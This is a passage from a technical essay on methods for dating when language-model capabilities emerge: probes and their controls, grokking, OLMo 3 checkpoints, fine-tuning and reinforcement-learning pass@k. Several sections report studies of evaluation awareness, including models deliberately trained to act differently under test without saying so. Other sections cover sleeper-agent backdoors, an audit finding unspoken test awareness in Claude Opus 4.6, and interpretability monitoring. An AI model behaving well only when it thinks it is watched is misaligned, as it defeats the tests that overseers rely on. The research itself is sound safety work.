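A probe can be accurate for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned. If 75% of the test words are nouns, a probe that always answers "noun" scores 75%, so researchers have to compare a probe's accuracy with the frequency of each class. A network with random weights also preserves a lot of information about its input, because different words still produce different activations. Researchers can measure how much this contributes by fitting a probe to an untrained copy of the model. This may be the most important control for dating, since without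 it they could attribute to training an "ability" that was there at step zero. A third control replaces the probe's direction with random ones, to check that the examples don't separate along almost any direction.

Another control is to give the examples random labels, as Barez, Wu and colleagues describe in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). If a probe learns these labels nearly as well as the real ones, its accuracy comes from its own capacity to learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues recommend simple probes for the same reason. A complicated probe may itself compute the property from other information in the activations.

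A probe that passes these controls shows that the information can be read out, but the model may not use it. Later layers may not use the information, or the probe may rely on something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency correlates with part of speech. Similarly, an infant's long look at the drawbridge suggests that the infant has some information about the hidden box, but not that the infant could use it to search. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

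To find out whether a model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations. The researcher can remove the part along the probe's direction and check whether performance drops, or copy that part from one prompt's activations into another's and check whether the answer changes to match. Both methods can mislead. For example, removal may also damage something else, and if it has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information.

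### Hidden progress in modular addition

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes the best-known case of progress inside a network before its behaviour changed. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of all possible pairs to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It soon memorised these pairs but got the others wrong. Thousands of passes through these pairs later, its accuracy on the others rose rapidly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

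Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It places the 113 numbers around a circle and adds by combining rotations. For a number a, it computes cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It then combines two numbers in the way given by a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For each possible answer c, the network computes a score close to cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 when c is correct. A single value of k separates the answers poorly. With k = 1, for example, the wrong answer next to the right one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several values of k, which puts the right answer well ahead.

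Once they knew this, the researchers could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much each one relied on the circles. They removed the circles' contribution to the output and measured the loss on the training pairs. The removal should barely affect a network that answers purely from memory, but it did steadily more damage over thousands of passes, while performance on new pairs stayed poor. The network's performance with the circles' contribution alone also began to improve before the jump. The jump came when training removed the memorised solution, which had been interfering with the general one.

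Removing the circles made the network worse at its task, which is better evidence than a probe could give. The loss on new pairs also fell suddenly, so pass/fail scoring didn't create the jump.

But the setting is unusual. The researchers could test every possible sum, and they measured progress towards an algorithm they had already found in the finished network. They could not have computed these measures during the run, because they did not yet know which values of k the network would settle on. The long delay also depended on repeated passes over a small set of examples and on a penalty for large weights, which favoured the general solution over the memorised one. A language model sees much of its pretraining text only once or a few times, so there is less reason to expect memorisation to hide a finished skill for most of training.

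Researchers have since looked for hidden stages in systems closer to language models. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026) describes two examples. Ye and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on chains of invented facts. They found that reasoning developed in stages, and located reusable intermediate results by copying activations between questions. Jin and colleagues (2026) altered activations at successive checkpoints of a model that reasons without writing its steps down. They found that the stage of training affected how faithfully the model's internal steps reflected its reasoning, which an analysis of the finished model would have missed. The transplanted attention patterns in Pythia are also evidence of a real change of mechanism, but that change happened when the behaviour began rather than long before it.

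### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is the case that matters most for alignment. A model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it increases with model size in four model families, but comparing finished models can't show when it emerges during training.

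Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau came closer to dating it in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026). They followed OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion weights through four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example responses), the model after preference training (training to favour the better of two responses), and the final reasoning model.

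The probe was built from 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study by Hua and colleagues (2025). Each pair presents the same task in two ways, one suggesting a real user and the other an evaluator. The probe's direction at each layer is the average difference in activations between the two versions. The test prompts came from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and from a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random benchmark prompt as more test-like than a random user prompt, so guessing gives 0.5.

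At the best layer, the probe scored above 0.7 in every model and at every stage, including the base models. Its score rose after supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off. Random directions stayed near 0.5.

To measure stated awareness, the researchers generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had another language model, GPT-5.4, grade them. A grade of 1 meant a weak or ambiguous hint, 2 an explicit statement, and 3 an answer that the model changed because it thought somebody was testing it. The table gives the share of responses at each stage:

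| Stage | 7B: any hint (1–3) | 7B: explicit (2–3) | 32B: any hint (1–3) | 32B: explicit (2–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 0.2% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 0.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

The two measures give different dates. According to the probe, both models could distinguish tests from real use by the end of pretraining. If the threshold is a hint in 3% of responses, both acquired the ability during supervised fine-tuning. If it is 5%, the 32B model acquired it only in the last stage and the 7B model never did. Explicit statements alone give no date because they didn't become more common after pretraining. They were slightly more common in the base models, though they appeared in at most 16 of 3,000 responses.

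The early date has weaknesses. Heidari and colleagues tested no checkpoints from within pretraining, so the end of pretraining is only the latest possible date. They also compared the probe with random directions but not with an untrained model. MASK prompts differ from ordinary conversations in topic, style and length, and even a random network might reflect some of these differences in its activations. The researchers argue that the probe is unlikely to rely on them because the pairs were matched. The matching is a good reason to trust the probe's direction more, but in Nemotron 49B, another model they studied, one version of the probe ranked the MASK prompts the wrong way round. They concluded that the sign of the separation in that model depended on the benchmark, which one would not expect if the probe measured a general sense of being tested.

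### Learning to say it

The later date may show when a model learned to mention tests. Heidari and colleagues had the base models answer directly, without reasoning at length first, so these models had less opportunity to comment on the situation. In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) partly checked whether this mattered by giving 444 harmful or adversarial prompts to five pretraining checkpoints of the 32B model and asking for written reasoning. The share of responses that followed the reasoning format rose from 0% to 68%, but even at the last checkpoint only about 1.2% of the reasoning mentioned a possible test. The format alone therefore doesn't explain why the base model rarely mentions tests.

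The training data explain more. Bharadwaj and Kirk looked at 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. The example responses for fine-tuning came from another model, DeepSeek-R1, and 21% of them mentioned a possible test. A model trained to imitate these responses would learn to mention possible tests whether or not it got better at recognising them.

In Bharadwaj and Kirk's experiments, preference training then sharply reduced these statements. This is harder to explain, because the preferred responses mentioned tests 8% of the time and the rejected ones only 1.6%. Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest that the model learned from the many preferred responses that didn't mention tests. A commenter on their post objected that preference training depends on the difference between the two responses, which should have raised the rate. Reinforcement learning, the last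 stage, raised the rate again, by about half on average. OLMo's developers did not release the responses that the model produced during that stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk could not check them for a similar cause.

Heidari and colleagues found no drop after preference training in the 32B model, so even the order of rises and falls depends on the prompts and the grader. They also regraded the responses with a looser instruction to score awareness from 0 to 100. The share of the 7B model's responses scoring above zero rose from 9% in the base model to 67% after fine-tuning. But the looser grader mostly gave high scores to reasoning about instructions, such as how to stay in an assigned role. Of 80 responses that it scored highly and the stricter grader scored zero, only four explicitly mentioned an evaluation.

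### One capacity or several?

These results could fit the graded account of infants' knowledge. A probe might detect a representation of being tested that is still too weak to make the model say anything about it. If so, the prompts that the probe ranks as most test-like should be the ones on which the model says it may be in a test.

Heidari and colleagues checked this prompt by prompt and found almost no relationship. The highest rank correlation at any layer of any of the six models was below 0.19. In four models, the highest correlation was lower than the best from random directions. It was higher in Qwen3-32B (0.188 against 0.134) and the final OLMo 3 7B (0.159 against 0.124). The results were similar when they took the activations from the end of the response instead of the end of the prompt.

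The low correlations are weaker evidence against the probe than they seem, because few responses contained any hint. If a share p of responses have a hint and a probe ranks all of them above all the others, the correlation is about √(3p(1 − p)). For the final OLMo 3 7B, where p is 3.2%, a perfect probe would reach only about 0.31. All the prompts also came from one benchmark, so the probe had to pick out the more test-like prompts from a set that were all tests. But the comparison with random directions accounts for both problems, and it still gives little sign that the probe measures what causes the statements.

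Intervening on the activations gave a different result. When the researchers pushed them towards the "evaluator" end of the probe's direction, average grades rose by up to 1.5 points on the three-point scale in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in the final OLMo 3 7B and 0.2 in the final 32B. So the direction can influence what a model says about being tested. It may not do so in normal use, because the strongest pushes were about as large as a typical set of activations. The researchers used random directions as a control for the probe's readings and their correlation with the grades, but not for these pushes. The effect grew from stage to stage in the 7B model, but in the 32B model it was strongest before any post-training.

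Behaviour may change at yet another date. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to Python code more often when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The main model's use of type hints still differed by 7.0% between tests and apparent real use, and a smaller model's differed by 65.3%. Because the researchers deliberately trained this habit, the result shows only that a model can respond to a test without saying so. But anyone who dates evaluation awareness by what models say could miss it.

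The simplest reading is that "evaluation awareness" covers several abilities: carrying information that distinguishes tests from real use, mentioning that distinction, and acting on it. The probe's date and the date of the first statements may then both be right, because they mark the emergence of different abilities.

### Items that leave the test as the model learns

Lam-Muir tried to follow hidden progress more directly in a model with only 30 million weights. The single-author study used one invented world, in which each question names a starting point and a chain of relations to follow, and the answer is one of 40 possibilities. One copy of the model trained on questions written in symbols and another on questions written in English-like sentences. Each copy moved on to the next chain length only after it got more than 95% of new questions right at the current one.

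The copy trained on sentences took 13,055 passes through its data to master three-step questions, compared with 70 for the copy trained on symbols. The sentence-trained copy then mastered four-step questions in eight passes. During the three-step stage, it had never answered more than 3 of 40 four-step questions correctly, and at the end of that stage it answered none. Lam-Muir points out that this sequence can't establish that the four-step ability had been growing unseen, since the model may have learned the longer questions quickly once it reached them.

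Probes offered some evidence that models carry information about an answer before they can give it. Lam-Muir fitted them to activations from just before the answer, using only questions that the model had not yet answered correctly:

| | Trained on sentences | Trained on symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Probe names the right answer | 5.6% | 10.2% |
| Same probe method, untrained model | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| Baseline from answer frequencies | 4.8% | 4.6% |
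| Guessing among 40 answers | 2.5% | 2.5% |

With sentences, the probe beat the frequency baseline of 4.8% by less than one percentage point. Only about 1.3% of random shuffles of the data did as well as the probe, but the shuffles averaged just 2.9% accuracy, so the test doesn't show that the probe beats the frequency baseline. The result with symbols is stronger. The probe more than doubled both baselines, and none of 1,000 shuffles matched it, although it still never correctly named 19 of the 40 answers.

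Lam-Muir had also planned to plot the probe's accuracy over training to see whether the hidden information grew. The plan failed because the test included only questions the model couldn't answer at the time, so the set of questions shrank non-randomly as the model improved.

Suppose there are 100 questions, 60 easy and 40 hard, and the model later learns 50 of the easy ones:

| | Probe's accuracy on easy questions | On hard questions | Questions left | Overall accuracy |
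|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 12% | 2% | 60 easy, 40 hard | 8% |
| Later checkpoint, nothing else changes | 12% | 2% | 10 easy, 40 hard | 4% |
| Later checkpoint, information doubles | 24% | 4% | 10 easy, 40 hard | 8% |

In the second row, overall accuracy halves although the probe still does just as well on each kind of question. In the third, overall accuracy stays flat although the information has become twice as readable. It is therefore impossible to tell from the overall curve alone whether the model changed or the mix of questions did.

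The obvious remedy is to follow a fixed set of questions that remain unanswered throughout the period. Lam-Muir checked whether one existed before collecting the activations. The set needed at least two questions for each of the 40 answers, and no two neighbouring checkpoints shared such a set. On average, only 54.6% of eligible questions remained eligible at the next checkpoint. Lam-Muir was therefore right to report no curve, because smoothing the data or relaxing the requirement would have produced a plausible curve that measured something else. Heidari and colleagues avoided this problem because they never dropped a prompt because of a model's response to it.

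### How far researchers trust these tools

Probes can be useful without explaining how a model works. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A simple linear probe ranked triggered prompts above ordinary ones more than 99% of the time, without being fitted to examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. A probe used only for detection can rely on a signal that the model itself doesn't use. However, Barez and colleagues list judging a model's safety from probe results alone as an inappropriate use of probing.

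Newer tools turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method turned up cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which was necessary because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward true descriptions.

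The interpretability team at Anthropic, which develops Claude, now focuses on work that can help with safety in the near term, including monitoring for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly, because newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models.

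Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how networks work. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose authors include Neel Nanda. The measures of progress in modular addition required a full explanation of the network, so anyone looking for hidden progress in a large model will probably have to rely on probes and translated activations for the foreseeable future, and test them in other ways.

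### From a readable signal to an onset

Most of those tests are feasible for evaluation awareness, because OLMo's developers have released checkpoints from the whole of training. A researcher could choose which layer to probe beforehand, then run the same prompts through every checkpoint, starting with the untrained model. The test prompts and user prompts should match in topic, length and style. The onset would then be the first checkpoint at which the probe clearly beats its score on the untrained model. A collection called *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from the group cbai-eval-awareness, offers finer detail on the start of fine-tuning, with checkpoints from a replication of its first 100 steps.

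The researcher also has to decide whether to fit a new probe at each checkpoint. Heidari and colleagues fitted one at each stage and found that the direction in the base model was similar to the later ones but not the same (a cosine similarity of 0.72 for the 7B model and 0.83 for the 32B, where 1 means identical). New probes may pick up different information each time, while a single probe fitted to the final model follows one signal but may miss an earlier form of it. A date is more credible if both methods produce it.

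A causal test is awkward at early checkpoints, because removing information can't reduce a behaviour that the model doesn't yet show. Researchers can start with a later checkpoint that behaves differently in tests. Removing the probe's direction there should shrink the difference, while removing a random direction should not. At earlier checkpoints, they can strengthen the signal along the probe's direction by a realistic amount and see whether the behaviour appears. If it appears only from the checkpoint where the probe begins to succeed, the probe has probably detected information that the model can use.

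The early signal should also predict later behaviour. Prompts that an early checkpoint represents as most test-like should be among the first on which the model changes its behaviour. Across repeated training runs, models that develop the signal early should also tend to change their behaviour early. If the probe succeeds but these predictions fail, the researcher should report the date as when the information became readable, not as when evaluation awareness began.

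## Fine-tuning checkpoints to find unexpressed capabilities

A probe can find information inside a checkpoint without showing that the checkpoint could use it in an answer. Researchers can also look for a hidden capability by fine-tuning, which means giving a copy of each checkpoint the same brief training on a task, and then testing the copies. If the original checkpoints all fail, but copies of later checkpoints do better than copies of earlier ones, pretraining was adding something that the ordinary test missed.

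In the worked example's terms, fine-tuning should raise *d*, the ability to handle the format, to nearly 100% at every checkpoint, so that the score measures *c*, the ability itself. But fine-tuning can also raise *c*. A fine-tuned copy that adds correctly after training on 10,000 sums may have learned to add from those sums.

### Gains that show only after fine-tuning

*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) applied this method to checkpoints spread evenly over the pretraining of OLMo-1B. In one task, MNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints did no better at this than earlier ones, even with four worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning for three passes through 6,000 examples, every checkpoint did much better, and later checkpoints generally did better than earlier ones. A researcher who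 tested only the original checkpoints would have concluded that pretraining contributed nothing to this task.

The result was the opposite on HellaSwag, where the model must pick the most sensible continuation of a description. The original checkpoints improved early in pretraining, and fine-tuning did not help at any point, even while scores were still poor. The two results are not quite comparable, because the copies tested on MNLI were fine-tuned on MNLI itself, while those tested on HellaSwag were fine-tuned on a general mixture of instructions.

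Sun and Dredze conclude that pretraining improved the model at MNLI in a way that it could not express without fine-tuning. But later checkpoints may instead learn more from the same 6,000 examples because they know more English. In that case, the rising scores show when the model became better at learning in general, and it acquired this particular skill during fine-tuning. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The paper is also inconsistent about which checkpoints gained most. Sun and Dredze write that earlier ones gained more than later ones, but also that the benefit grew until about step 424,000.

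Fine-tuning can hide abilities too. Copies fine-tuned on classification tasks such as MNLI scored 61% lower on average at writing summaries and questions than the original checkpoints did. A researcher therefore needs to fine-tune a separate copy for each ability, and a copy's failure at a task it wasn't fine-tuned on doesn't show that the original checkpoint would fail.

### Short fine-tuning in recent training runs

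Developers now use this method to follow their own models. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes an open model with seven billion weights. Its developers briefly fine-tuned a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining and five more from mid-training, all on the same examples. Scores rose on every test they report:

| Test after short fine-tuning | End of general pretraining | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
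| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval (following instructions exactly) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.2% | 72.6% |

The last checkpoint was fine-tuned for three passes through the examples and the others for two, so part of the rise may come from the extra pass. This is why the developers call the results diagnostic. The extra pass is unlikely to explain a doubling in mathematics performance, since mid-training used about 600 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of them mathematics. But the mid-training data also included instructions and worked reasoning, so later checkpoints had already been trained on the kind of answer used in fine-tuning. The curve therefore still reflects both mathematical ability and practice at the format.

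A fine-tuned score is not always the best a checkpoint can do. In the MMLU row, the score after fine-tuning is 44.2%, but when the developers tested the original checkpoints directly, the last five from general pretraining averaged 59.5% on a subset of MMLU. The test settings may have differed.

*No Second Run* (2026), which describes the training of a model with 30 billion weights, estimates the model's ceiling by taking its highest score across several test protocols. The developers also fine-tuned checkpoints briefly, because the ranking of models before post-training does not reliably predict their ranking afterwards. Some checkpoints continued to gain after fine-tuning when their direct scores seemed to have stalled. The highest score is a sensible estimate of what each checkpoint can do, but the protocol that produces it may change partway through training, as with OLMo 2's two question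 formats.

### Forecasting an onset

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuned checkpoints to predict when larger models would pass a test without fine-tuning. They measured each model's progress by its pretraining loss L, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text, and described its score on a task as a flat line followed by a slope:

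score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score before any improvement and A is the steepness of the slope. E is the loss at which improvement begins, which they call the point of emergence. Fine-tuning made emergence begin at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They modelled the shift as

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. To forecast emergence without fine-tuning, they set D to the number of worked examples in an ordinary prompt.

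If k is 0.05, α is 1 and C is 1.70 (invented numbers), the ability emerges at a loss of 2.13 after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples and 2.01 after 500. With five examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning, the formula gives 1.78. A small model that finishes training at a loss of 1.9 would fail the prompted test, but its fine-tuned copies would provide the data needed to forecast that a better model will pass.

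The researchers fitted the formula to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a model with 3 billion weights, that scored at or near chance on four tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems), CommonsenseQA and CoLA (a test of grammar). They then checked the forecasts on models with 7 and 13 billion weights. All four forecasts were within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. A nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

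They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, the first model in which the capability emerged had used 4.3 times as much computation as the best checkpoint needed for a successful forecast. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. One GSM8K forecast failed even though forecasts from both earlier and later checkpoints succeeded, so a single forecast could fail by chance.

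An error of 0.1 nats can be large in practice. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues predicted that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at a loss about 0.15 nats below that of the 70-billion-weight version. They estimated that this would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Near that size, an error of 0.1 nats could therefore mean more than a twofold difference in the number of weights. Within one training run, loss falls more and more slowly, so the same error covers more training near the end.

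The researchers leave open whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up its development. A forecast can be right in either case, so its success is not evidence that the small model already had the ability.

### Equal practice for every model

Fine-tuning can also make comparisons between separately trained models fairer. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. At the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. By then, some developers had begun adding instructions and exam-like questions to their pretraining data.

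The researchers fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The gap between old and new models then shrank to about half a percentage point on both tests, which is small enough to be due to chance. The Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 model families also followed similar curves after fine-tuning, although every Pythia model had previously done no better than chance.

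Emergence moved to smaller models but did not vanish entirely. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at these amounts of pretraining computation, measured in arithmetic operations:

| Practice questions | Computation at which scores begin to rise | Variation explained by a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 63% |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 80% |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 91% |
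| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 95% |

The last column shows how well a straight line fits scores plotted against the logarithm of computation. With enough fine-tuning, the capability emerged at about one twenty-third of the computation originally needed, and most of the apparent threshold became a steady trend.

On MMLU, the models seem to have learned mainly the answer format from the practice. When they chose among completions instead, the newer models had almost no advantage even before practice. Two other tests, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, also showed no real gap with completions, but gaps of 11 to 12 points appeared when the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options. These gaps shrank to about one point after the models practised on the roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions.

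The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because the older models may have caught up by learning, from 600,000 fine-tuning problems, mathematics that the newer models had already learned in pretraining. All of the models had finished training, so the results don't show how far equal fine-tuning would move a capability's onset within one training run.

### Eliciting an ability without training

If researchers can bring out an ability without changing a model's weights, they can't have taught the model that ability. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, did this with small models that generate pictures from a description. They trained the models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. To succeed, a model had to vary colour and size separately.

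Ordinary prompts began to produce small blue circles after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and failed in the others. The researchers then tried two other methods on the same checkpoints. In one, they added or subtracted the part of the model's internal activity that corresponded to a concept such as "blue". In the other, they prompted the model for a stronger blue than they wanted. Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, and neither worked much before then.

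This is good evidence that the models could combine the two properties before they responded correctly to an ordinary request. Park and colleagues think the later stage of training mostly connected the prompt to abilities the model already had. To test this, they gave earlier checkpoints the part of the final model that processes the prompt. In runs that eventually succeeded, these modified checkpoints produced the right pictures from about the point in training when the other two methods began to work.

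With photographs of faces, the models did not learn to draw a woman with a hat from an ordinary prompt within two million steps, but intervening on their internal activity produced such pictures from about step 500,000. Part of that result is due to the interventions themselves, which specify the desired change more strongly than a prompt does. They were also easy to design because the researchers knew exactly which properties mattered, whereas nobody has a similarly simple list of the abilities needed to prove a theorem.

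### Does reinforcement learning create reasoning?

The same uncertainty arises in a dispute about models trained to reason. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. This greatly improves scores in mathematics and programming. If the base model could already solve the problems occasionally, the training has mostly made it more reliable, and the ability should arguably be dated to pretraining.

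Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability r on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 1% with one attempt, 47% with 64 and 92% with 256. A test that allows 256 attempts will therefore usually detect an ability that almost never shows in a single answer.

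Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them with many. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised success on the first attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

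An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. After training, it solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 1% to 45%, but the share of problems it solves within 256 attempts falls from 92% to 50%.

### Lucky answers

Many attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts. If it could narrow the answer down to 50 equally likely numbers without solving the problem, that chance would be 99%. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing reaches 99% after 16 attempts.

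Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, the base model found a right answer to 25 very hard problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. The same was true of five of the six AIME problems they could judge, while a seventh was too unclear. They found the same overall pattern in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every test of the code. Guessing therefore can't explain all of their results.

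Lucky guesses may still explain some of the correct answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) had another language model grade the reasoning on five mathematics benchmarks and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were right. The base model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning, while its trained version kept high scores even under the strictest grading. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting the problems a model solves in at least a set share of its attempts, such as 20%. This excludes most lucky guesses, but also the real abilities that show only rarely, which are the ones this dispute is about.

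### Gains and losses behind the total

A model can learn to solve new problems even as the total number it solves falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems during training. Some that the model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but these gains were offset by a growing number of problems that it could no longer solve. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did.

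*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for the losses. If correct solutions to a problem are rare, the model may produce only wrong attempts early in training and settle on a wrong approach before it finds a right one. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) found a similar loss in a model with one billion weights. As reinforcement learning continued, the model succeeded more often on problems it could solve, but after four passes through the data it solved fewer problems within 16 attempts.

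Making existing skills more reliable can also produce new capabilities, by letting a model solve problems that it practically never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this happens with long solutions, which, like the ten-step plan, fail if any step is wrong. If a model gets each of 50 steps right 85% of the time, it succeeds in about three of 10,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would probably all fail. At 97% per step, it succeeds more than one time in five.

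*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives direct evidence that much of the early gain came from capabilities the base model already had. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small model, always choosing the most probable next token, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. When it sampled tokens at random instead, the base model solved these problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning.

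In these experiments, reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more frequent and sometimes added new ones. The models were small or medium-sized by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. They also found that training a base model on a stronger model's written solutions raised its success rate however many attempts it was allowed, so post-training can teach a model to solve new problems.

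Whether the ability dates from pretraining depends partly on how often a model must succeed to count as having it. A success rate of 1% is too low for Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, but it may be enough for someone who can check 256 answers automatically. Anyone who gives a date for "solving competition problems" should therefore report the success rate and number of attempts they assumed.

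### Checkpoints saved at a high learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually keep it fairly high for most of pretraining and lower it near the end, which improves the model's predictions. A checkpoint saved before they lower it can therefore look worse than it would after a little more training at a falling rate.

*Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) measured the effect of lowering the learning rate in models that produce text by gradually refining it. Lowering it improved loss by about 2.45%, with similar gains at different points in a run. At a loss of 2, this would be about 0.05 nats, half the error that Snell and colleagues allowed in a successful forecast. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), researchers lowered the rate separately for each checkpoint before comparing them, although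 this took more compute than a standard correction.

The size of the effect depends on how high the learning rate was. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, a higher rate made a model look worse during pretraining, but the model made up the whole difference when the developers lowered the rate to zero. Two models could therefore seem to differ midway through training even if they would end up equal.

These comparisons concern loss, so they do not show how much the learning rate would change when a particular ability appears. Qi and colleagues, who studied only models that had completed training, warn that mid-training checkpoints may also score lower on tests because the learning rate has not finished falling.

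Brief fine-tuning often ends at a low learning rate, so some of a checkpoint's improvement may come from the lower rate rather than from the fine-tuning examples. A researcher can check this by training another copy of the checkpoint on ordinary pretraining text with the same learning-rate schedule.

### Separating revealing from teaching

The best way to find out whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it is to vary the training. Here are invented scores for three checkpoints of one model on a test of reasoning about family relationships:

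| Fine-tuning before the test | Step 10,000 | Step 40,000 | Step 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 50 unrelated questions in the same format | 6% | 7% | 58% |
| 50 questions about families | 6% | 9% | 61% |
| 5,000 questions about families | 12% | 55% | 66% |

At step 80,000, practice with unrelated questions is almost enough, so the model probably had the ability and lacked only the format. At step 40,000, the score rises only after thousands of relevant questions, which suggests that the model learned the skill from them. A researcher who used only the last row would put the onset at or before step 40,000, which is probably too early. The unrelated questions should be easy, such as picking the option that repeats a word in the question, so that they teach as little reasoning as possible.

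The first column is a baseline. Fine-tuning on even 5,000 questions barely improves the scores of the checkpoint at step 10,000, so the high scores at step 40,000 can't come from the fine-tuning alone, and something in pretraining must have made the later checkpoint able to learn. Another useful baseline is the score a copy could get from patterns in the answers. On GSM8K, for example, always giving the most common answer in the training data scores 2.6%, and Snell and colleagues think their fine-tuned models learned patterns of this kind.

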